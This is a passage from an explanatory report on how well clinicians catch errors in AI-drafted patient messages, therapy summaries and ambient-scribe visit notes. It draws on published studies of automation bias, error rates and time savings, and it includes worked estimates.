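Delayed release gives Ruth time to think. By the following week she may feel able to share Thursday's entry, and because entries go out unless she stops them, she doesn't need the courage to send it herself. But the therapist starts Monday's session knowing nothing about the worst days of the week.

### Emergency overrides

An emergency override sends information without the patient's permission when the software detects a danger such as suicide risk. Therapists already make exceptions to confidentiality when a client is in immediate danger, and they normally explain this at the start of treatment. Brenner and colleagues want therapists to discuss crisis boundaries when they agree with clients on how AI will be used in treatment.

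The hardest part is deciding what counts as an emergency. If the software reacts only to a stated plan, it sends nothing on Friday. If it reacts to any hint of hopelessness, the therapist gets an alert that evening and can phone. A low threshold finds more people in danger but produces many false alarms, because serious danger is rare. If a clinic had 1,000 clients and five were at serious risk in a given week, software that caught 90% of those five and wrongly flagged 2% of the others would raise about 24 alerts, about 20 of them false.

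False alarms do harm beyond wasting time. One participant in the mood-monitoring studies disliked the idea of friends or relatives seeing a run of bad scores, because "they'd think I was suicidal and I wasn't anywhere near it." If Ruth learns that certain sentences prompt an unwanted call from her therapist, she may stop writing them, and the software will have nothing to detect when she is in real danger. Young people in one of the same studies wanted every screen of the app to have a button for contacting emergency services and another for contacting a person they had chosen. Such buttons raise fewer false alarms, but they can't help someone who doesn't want others to know they are in danger.

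How much the override sends matters too. The therapist needs Friday's remark and Ruth's answer about having no plan, and perhaps the mention of drinking, since alcohol can make people act on such thoughts. If one alert opened the whole week, the override would bypass every other choice she had made. The clinic also has to decide who reads an alert at eleven on a Friday night, because Ruth would lose some privacy without gaining any protection if nobody read it until Monday.

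### Omissions and silent summaries

Patients are likely to leave out what a therapist most needs to know. Ruth hides her drinking because she is ashamed of it, and that shame is part of why she came to therapy. Supporters of patient control can fairly reply that clients have always left things out, and that Ruth had already lied about her drinking face to face. But a therapist who hears a client describe her week knows it is the client's account, while the software's page of dated entries and charts looks like a complete record.

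Summarizing the data filters it further, in ways that neither Ruth nor her therapist chose. MIND, the dashboard that Zou and colleagues built, turns clinical notes, session transcripts, questionnaires and phone data into short statements about a patient. Some of these answer questions that the software derives from clinicians' interests. For the rest, a language model proposes at least 15 observations as clinically relevant, and a later step keeps four to six, so at least nine are dropped before the clinician opens the page. Each observation must also be shorter than 15 words, which leaves little room for what Ruth wrote on Thursday beyond "drank in midweek".

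Withheld data can also distort MIND's calculations. Some of them need a value for every day, and when one is missing, the software estimates it by drawing a straight line between the days on either side. If Ruth withheld her mood ratings from Wednesday to Friday, these calculations would treat her mood as having changed steadily between Tuesday's walk and Saturday's lunch. MIND's charts would still show the gap, so a therapist who looked at them could see that data was missing.

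Zou and colleagues asked 16 mental health clinicians to review two simulated patients, one with MIND and one with a plainer dashboard that showed the same data in four separate tabs. They had six minutes for each. On a seven-point scale, they gave MIND 5.75 for revealing hidden insights, compared with 3.93 for the plainer version, and 5.68 for supporting decisions, compared with 4.62. They trusted the two dashboards about equally. The ratings show that clinicians liked the summaries, but the researchers didn't grade what the clinicians said about the patients, so the study doesn't show whether they understood the patients better.

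Most of the 16 clinicians checked the underlying data before deciding. Two trusted the software too readily, in the researchers' view. One, who was fairly new to the job and had the highest possible score for a positive attitude to AI, said, "I trust AI fully." The other had more than ten years' experience and was among the least enthusiastic about AI in the group, so such trust isn't limited to beginners or enthusiasts. The more experienced clinician also found session transcripts too wordy to be useful in daily practice, and would probably not open one to check a summary. The sample is too small to show how common the problem is, and the clinicians were thinking aloud in front of researchers, which may have made them more careful than usual.

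The therapists who tried TheraTrack often trusted its summaries because they could trace each statement back to what the client had written. Sharing a summary without the transcript best protects Ruth's words, but it removes that check and makes the software's mistakes hardest for her therapist to find. Ruth could check the summary herself, since she knows what she wrote. She would surely correct a summary that exaggerated her drinking, but she might accept one that left it out.

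The clinic could at least tell the therapist how many entries Ruth had withheld, without saying what they were about. A note reading "four of seven entries withheld" would stop the therapist from mistaking the three entries Ruth chose to share for the whole week. But it would also give Ruth something to explain on Monday, and a therapist who pressed her about the number would in effect be demanding the withheld logs.

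## Do clinicians catch mistakes in what AI drafts for patients?

Ruth's therapist can't notice what Ruth has withheld. A doctor who reviews an AI-drafted reply is better placed, because the patient's message and the whole draft are on the screen together. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to support clinicians' inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Typically the software drafts a reply to a patient's portal message, and the clinician either edits and sends it or writes a new one. The portal inbox is therefore a good place to find out whether reviewers spot bad drafts, which is an assumption behind the case for approval.

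### Four planted errors

Joshua Biro, Raj Ratwani and colleagues tested this in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 invented patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained planted errors:

- One had a typo in the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
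- One answered a patient with signs of a possible blood clot and understated the urgency.
- One answered a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. The draft gave general advice about stomach viruses.

A careful reader can spot a misspelled drug name or an outdated vaccine rule in the draft itself. The replies about the clot and the sick child may read well, so a doctor finds the problem only by going back and working out what the patient's message means.

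Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and the ketoacidosis was missed by 15. On average, physicians missed the errors in about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. For each faulty draft, seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent it without edits, so at least four others edited it but left the error in. A clinic that treated every edit as proof of a proper review would count those messages as checked.

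Still, 95% of the physicians in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found the drafts helpful, 90% found them trustworthy, 75% safe to use and 70% accurate. These opinions had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error. But they mean that a clinic can't judge the safety of its drafts by asking the doctors who use them.

The study was small, and all the physicians worked in one hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area. The patients were fictional, so the physicians didn't know them. A doctor who remembered the child might have thought of diabetes. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and doctors may look less carefully in a clinic where dangerous drafts are rarer. All 20 physicians also worked from AI drafts, so the study doesn't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing the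 reply themselves.

### How often drafts are unsafe

In 2024, Danielle Bitterman's team at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, made an early estimate of how often AI drafts are dangerous. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to invent 100 cancer patients, each with a question for the clinic. Six radiation oncologists wrote their own answers, then reviewed and edited GPT-4's answers without knowing whether a person or software had written them. They considered 58.3% of the drafts fit to send without changes. If sent unedited, 7.1% could have put the patient at risk and 0.6% could have led to a death, most often because GPT-4 had not told the patient to get medical help urgently. The errors that Biro's team planted in the clot and ketoacidosis drafts were therefore of a realistic kind.

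The edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the answers the oncologists had written without AI. Some of this similarity was deliberate, since the oncologists often kept the educational passages. A draft therefore affects what the patient reads even when the doctor finds nothing wrong with it.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) examined drafts that Stanford's software produced for real patient messages between October 2024 and January 2025. A language model used as an automated checker flagged at least one error in 350 of 1,570 drafts (22%). A physician then read 100 of the drafts and found errors in 57, nearly all of them involving clinical reasoning.

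The 57% overstates how common errors were, because half of the 100 drafts the researchers chose were ones the software had flagged, compared with 22% of all drafts. The overall rate would be lowest if all 50 flagged drafts contained errors, which would leave errors in seven of the 50 unflagged drafts, or 14%. Unflagged drafts make up 78% of the total, so 14% of them is about 11% of all drafts. Adding the flagged 22% gives a rough minimum of 33%, so probably at least about a third of Stanford's drafts contained something this physician considered an error. The sample is small, though, and another physician might have judged the drafts differently.

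The 7% and one-third figures aren't directly comparable, because Bitterman's team counted drafts that could endanger a patient, while the Stanford physician marked errors of any severity, including breaches of the clinic's workflow. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, and current ones may make fewer mistakes.

Chen and colleagues measured errors in the drafts, not in the replies patients received. Their archive also contains the clinician's final reply to each message, so someone could check how many errors remained after editing. That would be better evidence than a simulation with invented patients.

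### What gets through

Until someone does that, we can only combine figures from different studies. Suppose software drafts 1,000 replies and 70 are unsafe, the same 7% rate as in Boston. If reviewers miss 65% to 75% of those, as Biro's physicians did with planted errors, about 46 to 53 unsafe messages reach patients. This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real clinic. The 7% comes from GPT-4's answers to invented cancer patients, the miss rate comes from primary care doctors editing other drafts, and doctors may find some kinds of error more easily than others.

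The sum also assumes that reviewers never make a safe draft worse, which is optimistic, given that overseers' edits to g-AMIE's work worsened more diagnoses than they improved. Let U be the number of unsafe drafts and S the number of safe ones. If reviewers miss a share m of the unsafe drafts and introduce a dangerous error into a share r of the safe ones, the number of unsafe messages that reach patients is

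U × m + S × r

With 70 unsafe and 930 safe drafts, the results are:

| Share of safe drafts that reviewers make unsafe (r) | Unsafe messages if reviewers miss 65% | Unsafe messages if reviewers miss 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46 | 53 |
| 1% | 55 | 62 |
| 2% | 64 | 71 |
| 3% | 73 | 80 |

Without review, 70 unsafe messages would go out. Review stops reducing that number once reviewers make between 1.9% and 2.6% of the safe drafts unsafe, depending on how many errors they miss. Biro's study was about planted errors and gives no figure for how often reviewers make safe drafts unsafe. A clinic could estimate this by asking a second doctor to compare a sample of drafts with the replies that went out.

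If reviewers almost never make a safe draft unsafe, review prevents about 18 to 25 unsafe messages in every 1,000. That can reasonably be considered worthwhile, but it is much less protection than patients probably imagine when they hear that a doctor checks every message. The benefit also shrinks as the software improves. If only ten drafts in 1,000 were unsafe and reviewers still missed the same share of them, they would fix about three. Making three of the 990 safe drafts unsafe would then cancel the benefit.

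### Whether the AI causes the misses

The physicians in Biro's study may have missed the ketoacidosis because the draft led them to think of a stomach virus, or because they were tired and would have missed it anyway. Only the first explanation is automation bias. To tell which is right, researchers need to know how clinicians perform without AI.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They preregistered the experiment, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. They showed nine real cases of acute respiratory failure to each of 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, alone or in any combination. Each condition has its own standard treatment, so the clinicians made three separate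 decisions per patient.

They handled the first three cases alone. For the other six, they had software that scored the likelihood of each cause from 0 to 100. One randomly chosen group saw every score, right or wrong. The other group used selective prediction, a design in which the software withholds the outputs most likely to mislead and tells the clinician to decide alone. For the conditions that the software had marked as potentially misleading, the results were:

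| Treatment decisions | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong scores lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, which is hard to explain by carelessness alone. Fatigue may have contributed, because the cases without AI always came first, but it doesn't explain why unnecessary treatment returned to its original level when the scores were withheld. Withholding them did not help the patients whom clinicians failed to treat. Diagnoses followed a similar pattern.

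Before starting, clinicians in the selective group had to confirm that a withheld score did not indicate whether the condition was present or absent. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some still took it as a sign that the condition was absent. Clinicians may also have paid more attention to the conditions whose scores they could see. In Ruth's case, a list that ranked tension headache and migraine but gave no score for a brain tumour might make her doctor less likely to look for a tumour.

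This was close to a best case for selective prediction. The researchers knew the right diagnoses and used them to withhold every wrong score, along with a few correct ones. Software in a clinic has to estimate which of its outputs are wrong, so it would still show some wrong ones.

Other experiments have found that wrong advice does harm, sometimes a great deal. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% correctly with right suggestions and 46% with wrong ones.

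Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions if they wished. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group got unaltered suggestions and scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. The other got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%. If the groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 23 percentage points. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't rule out that it helped somewhat, but the errors still lowered scores.

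A trial with real patients was more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes for patients who had used a chatbot called PreA with notes for patients who hadn't. An algorithm could barely distinguish the two sets, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans didn't differ significantly, so the physicians were evidently not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But a physician who agrees with PreA would write much the same note without it, and the comparison doesn't isolate the cases in which PreA was wrong.

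### Changes to the screen

If the draft misleads doctors, a better screen design might help. Biro and Ratwani, in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, suggest highlighting critical parts of a draft, such as the names of medicines, to remind doctors to verify them. This would probably have exposed the typo, but it couldn't have exposed the ketoacidosis because the draft had no words about diabetes to highlight.

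Another idea is to show the sources behind an AI's answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer from the AI system CORA with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answers.

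With CORA's help, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But the sources didn't reliably stop them from adopting CORA's wrong answers. In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong. Physicians who saw no support for CORA in the sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%), while those who thought at least one source supported CORA kept theirs in only eight of 23 (35%). The physicians judged for themselves what counted as support, so the difference may partly reflect harder questions, on which a wrong answer is easier to defend. Even so, citing a real source can make a wrong answer more convincing.

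Across all 48 decisions, Chanda's physicians resisted the wrong advice about 65% of the time, roughly twice as often as Biro's physicians dealt with a planted error. The tasks were very different, but one likely reason is that Chanda's physicians had already committed to an answer. A doctor who opens a drafted reply may read the AI's view before forming her own.

A clinic could ask the doctor to note her own assessment before the draft appears, but for portal messages this would use up much of the time the draft is supposed to save. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial by Everett and colleagues that tried AI both as a first opinion and as a second. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, although doctors working with the AI were not clearly better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* also cites an earlier experiment by Jabbour's group in which pictures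 explaining the AI's reasoning failed to undo the harm from biased advice.

Software can also check the draft before the doctor opens it. Chen and colleagues' checker found 30 of the 102 specific errors that the physician had marked. When it was also given up to five similar past messages with clinicians' replies, it found 59, but 75 of its 134 flags were wrong. A doctor who sees more false warnings than true ones may learn to ignore them, and may also read less carefully when a draft has no warning. The researchers compared the checker's labels with the physician's, but did not test whether doctors who saw the warnings would catch more errors.

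### The editing work

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, published in July 2026, warned that doctors may spend longer correcting AI drafts than writing replies themselves. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, fears that they will end up "playing AI janitor and fixing mistakes." The news release describes an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations, which sounds like a record of how that many AI drafts fared.

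In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues collected 146,000 replies that clinicians had written between 2020 and 2024, and used nearly all of them to train models. They tested AI drafts on three sets with 700 messages in total, and tested the commercial models only on the smallest set, which had 100 partly synthetic messages. Another language model compared each draft with a clinician's reply and estimated how much the clinician would have to add and delete. The researchers didn't time anyone editing the drafts.

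The estimate combines precision, the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall, the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers, into a single score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model when given suitable instructions, had a precision of 20% and a recall of 43%. A clinician would therefore delete about four-fifths of a typical draft and still have to write more than half of the reply. From the combined scores, the researchers concluded that the best models would reduce editing by 25% to 26%.

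The best AI drafts were about as useful as a colleague's would have been. For 40 of the messages, the researchers collected replies from three clinicians and treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, which would have reduced editing by 24%. Much of the editing must therefore reflect differences in judgement and style rather than mistakes, so a clinic can't take heavy editing as a sign that its doctors are catching errors.

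The drafts consistently asked about symptoms less often than clinicians did, a weakness that matters for safety. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions or training did so in 2%. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. Dartmouth gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested that the medicine might require some adjustment to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

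A doctor in a hurry could approve the diet advice without noticing a problem, because no sentence in it is obviously false. Training the models on examples built around such themes raised the share of drafts with symptom questions to 29%. Seegmiller and colleagues also suggest that, where clinicians differ most, software could prompt them to consider a theme instead of writing the text. A reminder to ask about other causes might also have helped with the ketoacidosis message.

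### Time saved and drafts ignored

Studies that timed clinicians have found small savings or none. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital who sent 919 replies over 16 weeks. They started from the AI draft 58% of the time but often deleted nearly all of it, so only about a quarter of the replies kept a meaningful part of the draft. Those replies took a median of 153 seconds in total, compared with 157 for replies from a blank page, a difference that could easily be chance. Clinicians chose when to use the draft and may have done so for easier messages. Use ranged from 21% in oncology to 100% in orthopedics.

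NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts save about 20 seconds per message, though the mental effort of reviewing them may offset the saving. Biro and Ratwani say primary care physicians receive almost 50 messages a day. Saving 20 seconds on each would free about 17 minutes a day, but only if the physician had a usable draft every time.

Most clinicians don't use the drafts often. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined 23 American studies, seven of them in working clinics. Average use in the early pilots was no higher than 20%, although one pilot reached 36% after nurses joined. None found a significant fall in reply time, and one found that clinicians spent longer reading. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI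 drafts, also found low use, inconsistent time savings and a need to edit nearly every draft before sending it.

Clinicians in several studies felt less burdened when AI drafted their replies. In one pilot that Hu and colleagues reviewed, scores for workload and exhaustion fell significantly even though reply times didn't change. Editing a passable draft may be less tiring than writing a reply from scratch. That helps people who answer messages late into the evening, but a doctor who feels relieved of composing a reply may also think less about what it should say.

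Doctors may accept drafts more readily in a simulated inbox than with their own patients. In Biro's simulation, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, while clinicians in another of the live pilots used only 2.6% of all drafts with little or no editing. Low use also limits the harm drafts can do. If clinicians used a random 20% of the 1,000 drafts in the earlier example, they would use only 14 of the 70 unsafe ones, and at the same miss rates nine to 11 of those would reach patients. They would write the other 800 replies themselves, with whatever mistakes they make unaided.

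As the drafts improve, clinicians will probably use more of them and have less reason to read each one closely. The Dutch clinicians who kept part of a draft started their reply a median of 53 seconds after opening the patient's message, compared with 34 seconds for those who began with a blank page. They may have spent the extra 19 seconds reading the draft, which offset the 14 seconds they saved on writing. A hospital that wants AI drafts to save time will be tempted to cut that time first.

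## Do clinicians catch mistakes before they enter the medical record?

An error in a visit note can spread further than one in a portal message, which usually reaches one patient, who can write back. The next doctor may copy the error into a later note, and billing staff and other AI tools may rely on it. Sorin and Klang (2026) argue in *AI Scribe Safety* that small errors can therefore compound after the note is signed. If a note leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next clinician may not know that she mentioned it. Insurers, disability evaluators, employers and lawyers may also read the note, according to MDLinx's *‘Please, please proofread your AI notes’*.

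Sorin and Klang give no figures for how often a scribe's errors spread this way, though clinicians have long copied old text, including its mistakes, into new notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) mention a draft that listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's. If nobody corrected the error, an insurer might ask the patient about the medicine years later.

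### From recording to signature

Suppose Ruth's doctor uses an ambient scribe when he examines her on Wednesday. Ruth agrees to the recording, software transcribes the conversation, and a language model drafts the note. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied University of California clinics where clinicians can use up to four drafted sections: the history of the illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. They edit the text and then sign the note. Editing took an average of 4.5 minutes per draft in simulations, according to the review *For the record*.

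A doctor who signs a note adopts it as his own account of the visit and takes responsibility for it, whoever or whatever wrote it. The signature doesn't prove that he read it. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, 2026) recommends that scribe software make users confirm that they have reviewed each note. The province's purchasing agency agreed to find out whether vendors could do this. But a doctor in a hurry could tick a confirmation box without reading the note. A log of how long he had the draft open and what he changed would be better evidence, though still not proof that he read it carefully.

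The audit found that nine of 20 scribes approved for use in Ontario had invented information or suggested treatments nobody had discussed (Tech Newsday, *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*, 2026). A provincial minister replied that this had happened in testing, not during appointments (Canadian HR Reporter, *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*). Will Falk, a consultant, told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the audit concerned scribes from 2024 and that "every serious deployment assumes clinician review". If he is right about deployments, the accuracy of the record depends on how well clinicians review the notes.

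A doctor who reviews the draft right after the visit can compare it with what he remembers, but one who reviews 20 notes in the evening may need the recording. *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences* (Gerke and Simon, 2025) points out that a hospital might destroy recordings for privacy and keep only transcripts without identifying details. If nobody had checked the transcript first, physicians would have only their memories to find its errors. Those memories may be worse than they used to be, since Medical Economics (2026) mentions anecdotes of clinicians who don't recognize their own AI-drafted notes. A clinic could keep each recording for a few weeks, so the patient has time to read the note, before deleting it.

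Clinicians would miss some errors even if they carefully checked the note against their memory of the visit. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tracked 20 interpreter errors through simulated visits. One AI scribe repeated 11 of them in its note, and the other repeated 12. Of the ten errors in which the interpreter misreported the patient's words, one scribe repeated eight and the other repeated all ten. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language would have heard the same wrong version, so the note would look right.

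### How often the drafts are wrong

Taylor and colleagues asked 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, to assess notes that an AI scribe had drafted from their own visits in July and August 2024. The physicians rated 356 of the 7,545 drafts. Of the rated drafts, 18% had omissions, 11.5% had invented information, and 9.3% had real information that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed. In 5.3%, at least one error posed a risk of serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which was not the plan.

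These physicians usually assessed the draft within hours of the visit, but they didn't systematically check it against a transcript, so they could have missed anything they had forgotten. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) did use transcripts in *One note in three*. They ran 142 consultations, some with actors and some scripted, through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors and proposed 5,898 that it considered important enough to check. Two models then tried to refute each one, with a third to break ties, and 618 remained. At least one of these appeared in 31.3% of the notes.

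Some of the errors were dangerous. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and one scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. A later doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Another scribe replaced ibuprofen, which the patient took for menstrual cramps, with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug. The scribes had no access to patient records, which might have supplied names and dates in a real clinic. Excluding errors in identity and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

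The rate also depends on how strict the checker is. When Fox and colleagues rechecked a sample of the possible errors with the same model, it confirmed 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one, so the share of sampled notes counted as containing an error ranged from 28% to 97%. Two clinicians upheld 32 of 33 findings that had passed the original check. They also judged all 13 of the rejected findings they saw to be real errors, although the researchers had picked ones that the models rated important. The 31.3% figure is therefore probably too low by a clinician's standard.

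Human notes contain errors too, and studies disagree about whether AI notes are worse. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. The clinicians' notes scored higher for all five. The gap was largest for a visit with background noise, where clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI scribes 20.3, according to epocrates. Two of the other visits included accented speech, and in one the speakers wore masks, NEJM Clinician reports. But *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe* found that AI notes beat handwritten ones in 48 of 49 encounters, tied in the other, and had far fewer serious errors.

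The human notes probably differed more between the two comparisons than the software did. A clinician who writes from a recording for a study has time to concentrate, while one writing by hand with patients waiting may write only three lines. Neither comparison included an AI draft that the doctor had corrected and signed, which is the note that matters most to patients.

### What clinicians change

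Clinicians do correct facts in AI-drafted notes. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared the drafts and final versions of 200 edited notes at the University of California, Irvine. Of the 713 changed passages, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% symptoms and 27.3% medicines, while only 7.2% replaced everyday words with medical terms or the reverse. In one note, a clinician changed a twice-daily dose from "Keppra one pump" to "Keppra 500 mg". Many changes may have added information that nobody had said aloud, so they can't all be counted as corrections of the AI scribe's mistakes.

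Zhou and colleagues compared 62,811 pairs of draft and final sections to see whether clinicians made the drafts more cautious. Where clinicians replaced text, they removed 6,990 expressions such as "likely" or "may" and added 10,381. The replacement text was about 43% longer on average, which could account for most of the increase. However, the most common single swap, from "likely" to "possibly" (71 times), suggests caution.

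Clinicians vary greatly in how much they edit. In Taylor's pilot, one physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words in each draft, while another changed 69.3%. Of the 960 notes with editing data, 14.9% went through unchanged. Many of these may have needed no changes, since the physicians found no problem worth rating in 68% of the drafts they assessed. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that four of 207 clinicians accepted their drafts with almost no changes. A clinic could start by checking such clinicians' notes against the recordings.

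None of these studies measured the share of errors that clinicians catch. Fox and colleagues had transcripts but no doctors signing the notes, and the Irvine researchers compared drafts with final notes without checking either against what was said. To measure that share, a researcher would need the recording, the draft and the signed note from the same visits.

In *For the record*, a more encouraging study of an older technology, human review of notes produced by speech recognition cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition tends to get words wrong, and a reader can often see that the wrong word makes no sense. Scribes sometimes make such mistakes too. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Dutch cardiologists describe one that transcribed the heart drug nebivolol as "patient reports no fun". But when a scribe leaves out a symptom, there is no odd word for the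 doctor to notice, and automation bias may make the doctor less likely to look for the omission.

### Time saved and harm reported in the trials

The two main randomized trials mostly measured time and exhaustion. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues at UCLA randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another AI scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. Over two months, time spent writing notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla compared with the usual-care group. The 1.7% fall with DAX could easily be chance. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the saving per recorded visit may have been larger.

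The trial relied on physicians' impressions to judge accuracy. Users of both scribes said they noticed clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", and the trial recorded one mild adverse event. Physicians used the scribes in about 15,000 visits. If 5.3% of those drafts had contained a potentially serious error, as at Davis, about 800 drafts would have had one. Physicians may have corrected nearly all of these errors. Others may have caused harm that nobody traced to the note, or may not have caused harm yet, since a wrongly recorded allergy is harmless until the patient needs the drug.

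*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) covers 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin who started using Abridge's AI scribe in three waves, in random order. High work exhaustion affected 56.1% of clinicians without the scribe and 35.4% with it. With extreme values excluded, clinicians spent about 20 minutes less per day on notes when they used the scribe. The reduction in after-hours work was no longer statistically significant after the same kind of adjustment.

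Notes in the Wisconsin project scored an average of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. The scores apparently came from another language model, and language models can be poor at noticing what a note leaves out, which Fox and colleagues examine in a companion paper. Professional coders also found that billing diagnoses matched the documentation better in AI-assisted notes (6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94 without AI assistance). A better match helps with insurance claims but doesn't show that a note is accurate, because an invented symptom can support a billing code just as a real one can. Afshar and Baumann warn that the vendor can change the scribe without notice, so a hospital would have to keep measuring accuracy after the trial.

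The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* reports on a larger but non-randomized study of 8,581 clinicians, in which AI scribes saved 16 minutes of documentation in an eight-hour day. If a doctor writes 16 notes in that day, one more minute of checking per note would use up the whole saving. The saving also depends on what the AI scribe replaces. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes an emergency department where physicians spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section for adult patients with an AI scribe, and 1.8 minutes with a human one. Lower exhaustion among clinicians may still justify the software, but if a hospital uses the saved time for extra appointments, they have less of it for checking notes.

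### AI as the first reader of heart recordings

In ambulatory heart monitoring, the original recording remains available, and the physician checks selected parts of it. The patient wears a device that records the heart's electrical activity for days or weeks, far more than a cardiologist can read. A technician usually uses software to review the recording first and sends the important parts to a physician. In *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Linda Johnson and colleagues tested whether AI could do the technician's job.

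The AI and 167 technicians each analysed recordings from 14,606 patients, lasting two weeks on average. Panels of cardiologists then judged a sample of 5,235 events that one or the other had identified. For critical disturbances of heart rhythm, the results were:

| | AI | Technicians |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of real cases found) | 98.6% | 80.3% |
| Missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients | 3.2 | 44.3 |
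| False findings per 1,000 days of recording | 12 | 5 |
| Share of reported cases that were real | 71.3% | 82.7% |

Across the whole group, these rates would mean about 47 missed diagnoses with the AI and about 650 with the technicians. The AI also raises more false alarms. For most patients, that is a good trade-off, because a physician can look at the heart trace and dismiss a false alarm but can't correct a miss in a stretch that nobody sent. This is less certain for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, because only 27.2% of the AI's reports of episodes lasting ten seconds or more were correct, and the study didn't test how physicians responded to so many false alarms.

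The study also could not count rhythm problems that both the AI and the technicians missed. The technicians worked with a different algorithm and might have done better with a newer one. Lund University discloses that Johnson has received consulting fees from Medicalgorithmics, the company behind the AI.

A scribe's draft is harder to check than a heart trace because the doctor usually compares the draft with his memory. Scribe software could make checking easier by linking each sentence to the moment in the recording that supports it, as RECOVER's dots open the patient's own words. Links would help a doctor find an invented allergy, but they wouldn't reveal omissions because a missing sentence has no link. A separate list of symptoms and medicines that appear in the transcript but not in the note might help doctors find those.

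### The patient as a second reader

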